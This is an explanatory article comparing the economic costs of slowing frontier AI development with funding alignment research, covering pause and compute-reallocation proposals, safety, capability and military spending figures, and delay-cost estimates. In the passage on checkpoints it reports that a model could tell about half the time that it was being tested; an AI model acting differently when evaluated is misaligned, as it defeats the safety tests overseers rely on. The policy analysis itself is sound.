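# Slowing frontier AI or paying for alignment research: how the costs compare

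## What is being compared when a slowdown is set against alignment funding?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Its practitioners worry most about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. In 2026 these are the newest models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies train and run them on compute, meaning chips, the data centres that house them, and electricity. If developers build AI far more capable than people before anyone knows how to align it, that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. A fair number of the people who build the models take that possibility seriously.

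The two ways to get more alignment research done before very capable AI arrives are to delay that AI and to give the research more money, people and compute.

The comparison comes from exchanges in about 2024 and 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers post. A proposed open letter there, *A better “Statement on AI Risk?”*, compared US spending on alignment and safety (under $0.1 billion a year, by its count) with a military budget of about $800 billion. Other posters compared safety budgets with what companies spend on making AI more capable. Some objected that it was better to ask for a stop to dangerous AI than for money, and a rough calculation of how far money can replace time followed. By 2026 the discussion of a slowdown had spread beyond the forums. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that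 employees of the leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development, should that become necessary. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has since asked for a slower pace in an essay.

### Forms of slowdown

Any measure that makes frontier capabilities arrive later counts as a slowdown. The term in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) covers a general loss of speed (for instance, if funding fell), a shift of people and money away from riskier lines of work, and a halt to whole categories of system until there is strong confidence in their safety. The 2026 proposals are more concrete, and many are rules about compute.

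A full pause is the simplest kind of slowdown. In its set of proposals *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, describes a version in which the government could require companies to spend all their compute on inference (running finished models to answer requests) for outside customers. This would leave no compute for training new models at the frontier, but the companies would still earn revenue. The pause would not be quite complete, because engineers could still make inference more efficient and companies could stockpile data beforehand for later training.

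Some training would continue under a slowdown. As a next step, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies use perhaps 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving about 5% for making models more capable. Alternatively, companies could let a model help with AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier (the project's guess is nine). Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the project's longer-range plan, a deal between the US and China, would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Supporters picture continued growth, and 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario with economic growth "roughly doubling every year". That scenario is imagined, so it is not evidence of what a slowdown would really cost.

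People disagree about whether slowing AI development is better than pausing it. The LessWrong post *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* proposes slowing development enough that the progress made in 2025 would take five to ten years, so that nobody has to judge when to stop or restart. A commenter replied that the right rate is just as hard to judge, and that a pause is simpler for governments to enforce. The commenter also conceded that hardly anyone had tried to work out in detail what a slowdown would look like.

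Both of these set the speed in advance. A checkpoint instead lets development run until a model shows a dangerous capability, such as very strong hacking, and then stops the company until it proves that it can control the model. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, likes the logic because the delay lasts only as long as the problem does. But this also means that nobody can estimate beforehand what the delay will cost, since it might last a week or several years.

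Delayed release is a borderline case. Companies keep building, but test each new model for longer before releasing it to the public. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count this as pacing, because capabilities inside the companies grow as fast as before. The delay therefore doesn't change the date on which a company first has a dangerous model.

Another option is to move compute from capability work to safety work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, would first set a threshold by defining which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks. Once a company crossed it, the government would encourage the company to shift chips and staff to customers, new applications, or research that makes further automation safer. The 25% rule pursues part of the same goal less precisely, and a regulator can hardly tell safety research from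 capability research. The AI Futures Project would address this by making companies publish the results. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would then pay for all of the work and give its competitors the benefit.

None of these measures would switch off today's models. Rodriguez points out that a government could stop all work on more powerful models tomorrow and everyone could go on using the present ones. Firms could also adapt them, build better software around them and reorganise their work to use them. Cruder measures, taken in a hurry, could disrupt current services. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the US and China had to halt together with no means of checking on each other, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, which would also shut down many of today's services. A ban on data centres, which IFP mentions as an example of a draconian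 response, would leave existing models running but restrict how many people could use them.

The loss from a typical slowdown is the extra benefit of models that do not exist yet. An estimate that counts the whole value of AI as lost applies to a policy that few people propose.

### Four things called cost

People who argue about the price of a slowdown, or of a research programme, use the word "cost" for at least four different things.

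- A budget outlay is money that a government, company or donor pays out. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. The money would pay for staff and equipment.
- Forgone output is what the economy would have produced and now does not, or produces later. Suppose a stronger model would have helped chemists find a drug in 2029, and the drug comes in 2031 instead. Patients go without it for two years, though no payment appears in anyone's accounts.
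- A fall in company value is a drop in what investors will pay for shares, because they expect smaller or later profits. If a pause became law and the market marked an AI company down from $1 trillion to $800 billion, its owners would be $200 billion poorer on paper that day.
- A transfer moves value from one party to another. While one company holds a model back, as Rodriguez points out, its rivals can release a better one and take its customers. The cautious company loses the revenue and the rivals gain it.

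These costs overlap, so adding them up counts some dollars twice. A lost sale, for example, reduces output and also contributes to the fall in share prices. They can even move in opposite directions, since a slowdown could reduce economic output while easing the finances of the companies it restrains. AI companies have to fund successive rounds of research while buying infrastructure to serve growing demand, and Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, notes that a coordinated slowdown could relieve some of this financial pressure. Hsiao adds that public evidence does not establish this as the motive for the recent calls for a slowdown.

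Forgone output matters most for society as a whole and is the hardest of the four to observe. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asked how much growth a pause would take away over one year, five years or longer, and had seen no great analysis of it. One view is that the early losses would be small. The National's opinion piece *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues that most firms are nowhere near exhausting the AI they already have. It cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis estimating that generative AI was used in 5.7% of working hours in August 2025. The argument is fair where firms are slow to adopt AI, but some of the low use may come from the limits of the models, in which case better models would raise it.

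Dividing a fall in the value of AI companies by the amount spent on alignment research gives a ratio that means very little, because the two figures measure different things. In an invented example, a slowdown cuts the value of AI companies by $5 trillion, a thousand times the budget of a $5 billion grant programme for alignment research. The grants pay for researchers and chips, which then cannot do other work. The $5 trillion is a change in an estimate. A share price is roughly what expected future profits are worth today after discounting, and it can drop in an afternoon without leaving any person or machine idle.

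Some of the missing profit will also go to rival companies, or stay with customers who spend the money on something else. ChinaTalk expects US companies to take a hit in a slowdown, but doubts that the lost revenue would necessarily flow to Chinese ones. But share prices leave out whatever customers gain from AI beyond what they pay for it, so the loss to society could be larger than the loss to shareholders. Postponing profits also does much less damage than destroying them. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a stream of profits worth $5 trillion today is worth about $4.54 trillion if all of it arrives two years late, a loss of some $465 billion, or less than a tenth of the original value.

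A more practical objection is that deciding against a slowdown does not give a legislature $5 trillion to spend on research, because shareholders keep the money.

Which option is more expensive can depend on what counts as a cost. A slowdown would take little public spending. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order one now with little setup, and the public bill would be mainly for auditors. A government that considered only its own spending might well prefer a slowdown to a large grant programme, but the slowdown would very likely be far more expensive if the comparison included forgone economic output.

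### Cost per percentage point of risk

A usable comparison has to count the same kind of cost on both sides and divide it by what the cost buys. The cost that belongs here is what society as a whole gives up, which means the people and equipment that an outlay ties up, plus forgone output. Transfers drop out, though they matter a great deal for who objects. What the cost buys is a fall in the catastrophe probability, the assumed chance that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. That gives the unit for everything that follows:

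cost per point = total cost ÷ (risk before − risk after, in percentage points)

In a made-up example, a two-year delay costs $600 billion in forgone output and lowers the risk from 20% to 17%, which works out to $200 billion per percentage point. A research programme that costs $20 billion and lowers the risk from 20% to 19.9% also costs $200 billion per point, even though its total cost is thirty times lower. Economists already put a value on small changes in the risk of death, so the cost per point can also help show whether a reduction is worth paying for, as well as which option is cheaper. Stanford GSB (2026), the university's business school, gives the economist Charles Jones's version of the calculation, in which a life is valued at $10 million and sparing one person a 1% chance of dying is therefore worth $100,000.

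The formula needs three quantities that nobody has measured: the starting risk, what a year of delay removes, and what a billion dollars removes.

Estimates of the starting risk are only judgments, and they vary enormously. The starting risk limits how much any policy can achieve, since no policy can take ten percentage points off a risk of 2%. But it may matter less than one would expect for choosing between the options. Suppose a delay would cut the risk by a fifth and a grant programme would cut it by a fiftieth. The delay then removes ten times as many percentage points as the grants whether the risk starts at 2% or at 50%, so the starting risk affects only whether either option is worth pursuing. This reasoning fails if the worlds where risk is high are also the ones where alignment is so hard that funding doesn't help.

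Some writers have estimated how risk changes with more time, but their figures don't isolate the effect of a year of delay, because the amount of safety work and the quality of the precautions change too. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with great political will and about ten years of lead time, and at 75% with almost no effort. In an example the AI Futures Project gives explicitly for illustration, careful regulation in the US alone lowers the risk from 75% to around 40%. The project thinks such regulation can gain a year or so at most.

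The value of an extra year also depends on when it comes. The AI Futures Project would rather have the extra time late, when AIs are good enough to help with alignment, and warns that a constant cap on research compute adds most of its extra time early.

The effect of a billion dollars in alignment funding is even harder to estimate than the effect of a slowdown. The money has to produce trained people and experiments, the experiments have to produce methods that work, and companies have to use those methods. Any of these steps can fail. The first billion will also probably buy a different amount of progress than the tenth.

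It is possible to slow frontier AI and also fund alignment research. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety progress takes time even if AIs do most of the alignment work. He also rejects the advice to give up on technical research and campaign only for restraint.

Each option also affects how much the other costs and achieves. A slowdown gives new researchers time to finish their training, so a grant may achieve more. Funding better tests could shorten the waits at checkpoints. Rodriguez objects that current tests cannot show a model to be safe, partly because OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and a company that cannot prove safety may wait a long time. Each option can also make the other less useful. If research funding removes most of the risk,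 a delay has less left to remove. A pause could make the funding less productive if researchers need to study more advanced models to make further progress. This worry comes up in the comments on *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, where one commenter replies that theoretical alignment work has received almost no effort so far, and that a government could lift the pause if the theory got stuck.

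## How much is spent today on AI safety, AI capabilities and armed forces?

Safety spending is the money, staff and compute used to reduce harm from AI. The parts that outsiders can estimate total about $3 billion for 2026. Donors account for roughly $1.8 billion, if they give as much as expected, governments for a little over $0.1 billion, and compute at one company, Anthropic, for the remaining $1 billion or so. The true total must be higher, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also do safety work and there is no comparable figure for them. Alignment research gets only part of the money, and public figures rarely show how much.

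### Donors and governments

Donors gave roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025. About $400 million of that came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), counting only the 226 grants it lists publicly. The foundation is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises other wealthy donors, directed over $60 million, more than twice its 2024 figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million, and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic gave about $30 million. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave $10 million through 27 grants.

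The figure of $1.8 billion for 2026 is a forecast, and parts of it are uncertain. Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion makes up more than half. Longview's share, about $350 million, assumes that it will give as much in the second half of the year as in the first, based on the running total on its website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. It plans to give $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, and perhaps a quarter of that will go to what it calls AI resilience. The total also counts some money twice, because large funders give to smaller funds that then make their own grants.

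The spending counted here as "safety" covers many kinds of work. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience work includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits for AI, certification of data centres and off-switches, so a little of the money counted in these comparisons as an alternative to a slowdown pays for advocacy in favour of one.

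People in forum arguments still cite a much lower figure for 2024, a little over $100 million. It comes from a running count that added up grants in the databases of the main funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. Its coverage of other spending was incomplete. The 2023 edition estimated the contribution of four AI companies at about $32 million by multiplying the estimated size of each safety team by about twice a typical salary. It assumed 10 to 40 safety staff at Anthropic and 5 to 20 at OpenAI. This method leaves out most of the compute, a limitation stated in the count itself. The count also included only about $1 million in a normal year for academic research not paid for by the main funders. Giving has certainly grown since, but part of the apparent jump from $100 million to $550 million in a single year comes from counting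 more funders.

Governments spend far less on AI safety than donors. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and does some safety research, has had about £66 million a year, or roughly $90 million. It also runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme that opened in July 2025 with £15 million from the government and outside partners. This is one of the few public sums that clearly go to alignment research. In the US, Congress provided the office that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation with up to $10 million for 2024, about an eighth of what IFP now wants for it. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, offered contracts worth about €9 million in 2025 for outside technical help with safety. Public and private money can overlap. Of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation announced for AI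 safety research over 2023 and 2024, $5 million came from Open Philanthropy.

### What Anthropic's safety compute costs

The companies' own safety work used to be the largest gap in these estimates. Anthropic partly filled it in September 2026 with a post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that gives a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. About 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out.

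Turning 6% into dollars requires the size of the compute bill. Anthropic's registration statement, the document a company files with the US regulator before it sells shares to the public, has most of what is needed. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* gives revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute in that quarter. Dividing the first by the second puts the compute bill at $5.56 billion. Over the first half of the year, serving paying customers took at most 27% of the compute, which leaves at least 73% for everything else. So:

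$5.56 billion × 0.73 × 0.06 ≈ $0.24 billion a quarter

That is a little under $1 billion a year.

The estimate is rough. The 6% comes from a single week after the quarter had ended. The 73% is too wide a base, because it includes free users and staff who use Claude for ordinary office work, while the 6% applies only to AI research. Tom's Hardware estimates that removing free users would leave at least 66%, which would lower the result to $0.22 billion. But the estimate could also be too low, because Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Anthropic also acknowledges, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research depends more on skilled people than on chips.

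The missing salaries could matter a good deal. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to the filing cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That figure doesn't show how many of them work on safety. If 300 did, at a full cost of $1 million each (both numbers are invented), they would add $0.3 billion a year, or nearly a third of the compute estimate.

The total is also growing quickly. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If the shares stayed the same, about $0.44 billion of that quarter's spending went to safety compute, but nobody outside the company knows whether they did. At this rate of growth, a company can quadruple its safety compute in a year without increasing safety's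 share of its research.

The labels "safety" and "capabilities" are the hardest part to check. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the figures. They would count work as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety, and they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. In one made-up disclosure, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other research and another 4% for safeguard classifiers, the programs that watch customers' requests for misuse. The company's safety share is 8% if those classifiers count as safety and 4% if they don't. Dean and Larsen think a robust audit could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could exceed the entire 4% share, or equal three-quarters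 of the 8% share.

### What companies spend on capabilities

Capability spending is the money, staff and compute that build and run more capable AI. The large figures quoted for it are usually capital expenditure, which is what companies spend on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put this at nearly $700 billion for the large cloud companies in 2026. After the first-quarter results, the Financial Times counted about $725 billion in planned spending at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a nonprofit that tracks AI development, puts companies' actual spending at $156.1 billion in the first quarter, up from $140.6 billion in the quarter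 before, and projects more than $1 trillion for 2027.

Much of this money has little to do with frontier research. Axios notes that some of it goes to data-centre leases and power contracts for future capacity, or to maintaining existing systems. Chips and buildings also last for years, so a company that buys $100 billion worth in 2026 will still be using them in 2029.

Much of the hardware also goes to users other than the frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute for research, training and serving customers combined. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Attributing half of the $725 billion to the frontier developers, and two-thirds of that half to research based on Anthropic's proportions, gives a crude estimate of about $240 billion,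 which is probably still too high.

The compute bills of the frontier companies are a better guide. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's expected compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 amount. Anthropic's should come close to $30 billion if the fourth quarter matches the third. Both figures include the cost of serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026, though this also includes internal use. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers. The total of $6.8 billion is close to the $7.3 billion for all computing that year that thezvi quotes from the Wall Street Journal.

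Adding these bills to capital expenditure would count the same data centre twice, once when Amazon builds it and again when Anthropic pays to use it. Anthropic rents much of its compute from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which use the rent to recover what they spent on the buildings and chips.

Long-term contracts also inflate the numbers. By Tom's Hardware's count, the filing lists compute deals worth about $782 billion to $807 billion, close to the US military budget given in the open letter from LessWrong. But the deals run from 2026 to 2036. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest will average $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. The total also depends on what is included. Kahawatungu gets roughly $637 billion from the same filing, which matches the Tom's Hardware count without a hardware agreement with AMD and some later Google chips whose price Tom's Hardware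 had to estimate. The Wall Street Journal reported around $450 billion for cloud computing agreements alone.

If OpenAI divided its compute as Anthropic does, it would spend about $2.2 billion a year on safety compute (6% of 73% of $50 billion). The $3 billion total for the whole field excludes this figure because there is no evidence that OpenAI divides its compute that way. Including it would nearly double the total.

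### Armed forces and the ratios

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the standard source for military budgets, put world military spending in 2024 at $2,718 billion. The US spent $997 billion and China an estimated $314 billion. SIPRI's totals are larger than the budgets governments announce. For the US, it adds nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy and military aid to other countries, which helps explain why the open letter's US figure was only about $800 billion. For China, it adds spending that the official defence budget leaves out. SIPRI revises the series every spring, but one more year of growth would make little difference to ratios this lopsided.

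| Item | Amount | Period | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors, AI safety | About $0.55 billion | 2025 | Funders' grant lists and announcements | Research, policy and training; some double counting |
| Donors, AI safety | About $1.8 billion | 2026, expected | Funders' plans and extrapolation | The same, plus the OpenAI Foundation |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $0.09 billion a year | 2025 | UK government | Testing, research and advice |
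| Anthropic, safety compute | About $0.24 billion a quarter | Second quarter of 2026 | Calculated from Soni, Tom's Hardware and Kahawatungu | Compute only, no salaries |
| Anthropic, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | First half of 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Compute, without paying or free users |
| Anthropic, all compute | Nearly $10 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Josh You | Research and serving customers |
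| OpenAI, all compute | $50 billion | 2026, expected | Epoch AI | Research and serving customers |
| Capital expenditure of four large technology companies | About $725 billion | 2026, plans after first-quarter results | Financial Times | Data centres, chips and other long-lived assets |
| Armed forces, world | $2,718 billion | 2024 | SIPRI | All military spending |
| Armed forces, US | $997 billion | 2024 | SIPRI | Includes nuclear weapons and military aid |
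| Armed forces, China | $314 billion | 2024 | SIPRI | An estimate, above the official budget |

The trillions of dollars in the market value of AI companies have no place in this table, because a share price is not spending.

The four companies' capital expenditure is about 240 times the $3 billion of identifiable safety spending. The US military budget is about 330 times that $3 billion, China's about 100 times and the world's about 900 times. The combined compute bills of OpenAI and Anthropic, at around $80 billion, are about 27 times as large as safety spending. Anthropic uses about 16 times as much of its research compute for other work as for safety work.

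Only the last of these ratios compares like with like. It compares two uses of research compute at the same company in the same week, and the same people decide on both. It is also the least dramatic ratio, which may be why the others come up more often. The ratio of 27 compares safety spending by donors, governments and one company with the compute bills of two companies. The larger figure in the capital expenditure ratio includes a great many chips that will never train a frontier model.

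The military ratios are good evidence that a state could afford to pay. The $3 billion is about what the US armed forces spend in a day. A government that finds $997 billion a year for defence could find $10 billion for alignment research without a new tax or any visible strain. Military budgets also show that voters accept large, permanent costs to guard against disasters that may never happen. The open letter used this sort of reasoning, which is sound as far as it goes.

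Being able to afford a sum for alignment research doesn't make it good value. To decide whether to move a billion dollars from defence to alignment research, one would need to know what the last billion in defence buys and what the next billion in alignment would buy, and the spending totals aren't enough to work out either. Defence might be overfunded, in which case matching its budget would repeat the error. Part of each country's defence budget also only offsets part of another's, because countries arm against each other.

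The size of military budgets is not evidence that a research field could use similar money well. Armed forces spend on soldiers' pay, fuel, ships and pensions, through institutions they have had a long time to build. Alignment research received a few hundred million dollars from donors in 2025, and it has too few experienced people to supervise a sudden hundredfold increase, even if a government could afford one.

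The comparison is fairer when it uses only public money from one country. The UK's institute gets about a thousandth of what the UK spends on its armed forces, which SIPRI put at about $82 billion for 2024. The $10 million that Congress provided for the American office in 2024 was about one hundred-thousandth of US military spending. These ratios are some evidence of the two governments' priorities, unlike the ratio of 330, in which most of the money on the smaller side comes from private donors and a private company.

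### The shares people have asked for

Several proposals would set safety spending as a share of AI spending instead of a sum in dollars. The best-known came from OpenAI, which in July 2023 announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to align AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 both men left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

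The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and that amount would stay fixed while the company grew. Josh You finds that OpenAI's compute spending is rising about threefold a year. At that rate it grows 27-fold in three years, so a fifth of the 2023 budget would be less than 1% of the 2026 budget. OpenAI could have fully kept its promise and still be spending a smaller share on safety today than Anthropic reports spending.

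*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues, calls on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Those budgets include salaries, and "ethical use" includes work on fairness and misuse that has little to do with alignment. The AI Futures Project suggests devoting 25% of all compute, including the compute that serves customers, to safety research.

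The last two proposals would require almost the same amount of safety compute. In Anthropic's second quarter, a third of non-customer compute would have been about $1.35 billion, and a quarter of all compute about $1.39 billion. Anthropic spent an estimated $0.24 billion on safety compute that quarter, so either proposal would have required between five and six times as much, not counting any increase in staff.

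Neither figure comes from a calculation of what the money would achieve. Charles Jones's case for spending at least 1% of GDP, by contrast, starts from the value people put on their own lives. A third is a round number that reflects the view that safety should be roughly comparable with capabilities. It might be far too little if alignment is hard, or more than researchers could use.

A required share would also give companies a reason to relabel their work. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company that has to reach 33% will be tempted to count all of it. Dean and Larsen list the misclassifying of capability compute among the attacks that worry them most, and they warn that it can happen without any intent to deceive. Their strict rule would prevent some of this, but it would also exclude research that is useful for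 safety and happens to improve the product. Anthropic's 6% leaves out work that served both purposes equally, so a looser rule would have raised its share that week without any change in the research.

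## What would delaying frontier AI by some years cost the economy?

The main cost of a slowdown is that output arrives later. The standard way to estimate this cost is to assume all future benefits arrive later by the length of the delay, then calculate how much less they are worth today.

Call the present value of AI's future benefits V. Present value means what the benefits are worth today after discounting, and the discount rate r is the rate at which a benefit loses value for each year that people have to wait. If a slowdown pushes everything back by D years:

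cost of delay = V × (1 − e^(−rD))

The term e^(−rD) is the fraction of the value left after a delay of D years. With r at 5% a year, that is about 95% after one year, 90% after two and 61% after ten.

As an invented example, suppose frontier AI would add $1.5 trillion a year to US output, permanently. At 5%, that stream is worth $30 trillion today ($1.5 trillion divided by 0.05), and a two-year delay costs:

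$30 trillion × (1 − e^(−0.1)) ≈ $2.9 trillion

Adding up the two missing years without discounting gives $3 trillion, which is nearly the same. The discount rate barely matters here. The cost is about $2.9 trillion at 3% and $2.7 trillion at 10%, because a higher rate lowers the present value of the benefits but raises the share of it lost with each year of delay. The rate matters more when the benefits are far off. If the $1.5 trillion a year only starts in ten years, the same delay costs $1.7 trillion at 5%.

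Because a typical slowdown leaves existing models running, V should count only the benefits that depend on new ones. The two-year delay costs $2.9 trillion if all of the benefits depend on new models, $1.4 trillion if half do, and about $0.6 trillion if a fifth do.

The formula also assumes that the benefits arrive unchanged after the delay. They might be larger if firms and schools used the time to prepare, but a delay that broke up research teams could set progress back by more than D years. V also has to include the chance that advanced AI goes badly, in which case there may be no benefits to postpone.

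### What the forecasts imply

Published forecasts of AI's effect on output differ enormously, so the assumptions behind them matter.

The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lower estimates in 2024, that AI would add 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) gives the total as 0.7% after ten years. Acemoglu assumes that AI helps with a narrow set of tasks, spreads slowly and leads to little reorganisation inside firms. Summary tables like Apollo's need some care because sources can report the same paper differently. Apollo lists a 2024 paper by Aghion and Bunel at 0.2 to 0.4 points a year, while *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives the same paper's range as 0.5 to 1.3.

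The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, is only a little more optimistic. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) uses Acemoglu's method, which multiplies the share of GDP that AI affects by the saving on that work. He estimates that 40% of GDP is exposed to AI, expects firms to find it worth automating 23% of the exposed tasks, and starts from a 25% saving in labour costs. He projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075.

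Acemoglu put the exposed share at 20%, although he and Arnon started from the same classification of tasks. Much of the gap arises because Arnon counts tasks where AI could do between 50% and 90% of the work, and Acemoglu leaves them out.

In 2023 Goldman Sachs was much more hopeful, expecting generative AI to raise world GDP by 7% and US labour productivity growth by 1.5 points a year over the ten years after businesses widely adopt it (*Forecasts of AI growth extended*, 2025). The same catalogue lists newer figures of 0.2 points a year from the International Monetary Fund and 0.4 to 1.3 from the OECD, so Goldman's forecast is now at the high end for institutions of this kind.

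Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public to forecast economic growth. The median answer in every group was 2.5% a year, against a typical official or private forecast of 2.0%. When experts were told to assume very rapid AI progress by 2030, their median answer rose to around 4%. The experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. So even a reliable forecast of capabilities would leave the cost of a delay quite uncertain.

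The newest estimates come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's own institute. It presents three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. By 2030, US GDP is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% higher than it would be without AI, and is growing at 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year. Korinek and colleagues say the middle scenario resembles forecasts such as Goldman's and Penn Wharton's. That is true of Goldman's, but Arnon's current numbers for Penn Wharton are lower than even the modest scenario.

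They compare the extreme scenario to models such as Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which links investment in compute to automation and growth. *GATE* gives no single forecast because its results depend on assumptions that users choose. According to The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*, Dario Amodei has made a similarly extreme prediction, that US growth will rise from 2% to between 10% and 15%. The article calls this an illusion. It argues that even if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, output would rise by only 20%, because those sectors make up about a fifth of the economy. A 20% rise would still be larger than most of the forecasts above.

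The table below applies the delay formula to these forecasts. The calculations use a 5% discount rate and a $30 trillion US economy that changes only because of AI. Each gain grows steadily until the forecast's horizon and then stays at that level. Every benefit is assumed to depend on new models, so the figures are for a delay of AI's whole contribution.

| Forecast | Gain over an economy without AI | One-year delay | Two-year delay | Ten-year delay |
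|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, from Apollo Academy | 0.7% after ten years | $0.16 trillion | $0.31 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 1.6% by 2030 | $0.42 trillion | $0.83 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Arnon | 1.5% by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 | $0.54 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $4.4 trillion |
| Karger and colleagues, median | 0.5 points of growth a year for ten years | $1.2 trillion | $2.2 trillion | $9.3 trillion |
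| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 8.3% by 2030 | $2.2 trillion | $4.3 trillion | $18 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs, from *Forecasts of AI growth extended* | 1.5 points a year for ten years | $3.7 trillion | $7.2 trillion | $30 trillion |
| Karger and colleagues, rapid progress | 2 points a year for ten years | $4.9 trillion | $9.6 trillion | $39 trillion |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 32.4% by 2030 | $8.6 trillion | $17 trillion | $69 trillion |
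| Amodei, low end | 10% growth for ten years | $25 trillion | $49 trillion | $200 trillion |
| Amodei, high end | 15% growth for ten years | $51 trillion | $99 trillion | $410 trillion |

The highest two-year cost is about 300 times the lowest, so anyone who quotes a single figure has in effect picked a forecast.

Some of the simplifications make the costs too low. If the rest of the economy grew by 2% a year, a two-year delay to a gain that took ten years to build up would cost roughly a tenth more. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so a worldwide delay could cost up to four times as much. The scenarios that stop at 2030 leave out everything AI would add afterwards, which matters most for the extreme scenario.

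The bottom rows are probably too high, because interest rates would not stay at 5% in an economy that grew by 10% a year. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a post by an investor, predicts rates in 2029 of roughly 11% without AI regulation and 7% with a pause. At 11%, the two-year cost at the low end of Amodei's range falls from $49 trillion to about $34 trillion. People in such an economy would also be richer, so an extra dollar would benefit them less. However, the estimates leave out the lives that earlier medical advances would have saved, because GDP does not count them.

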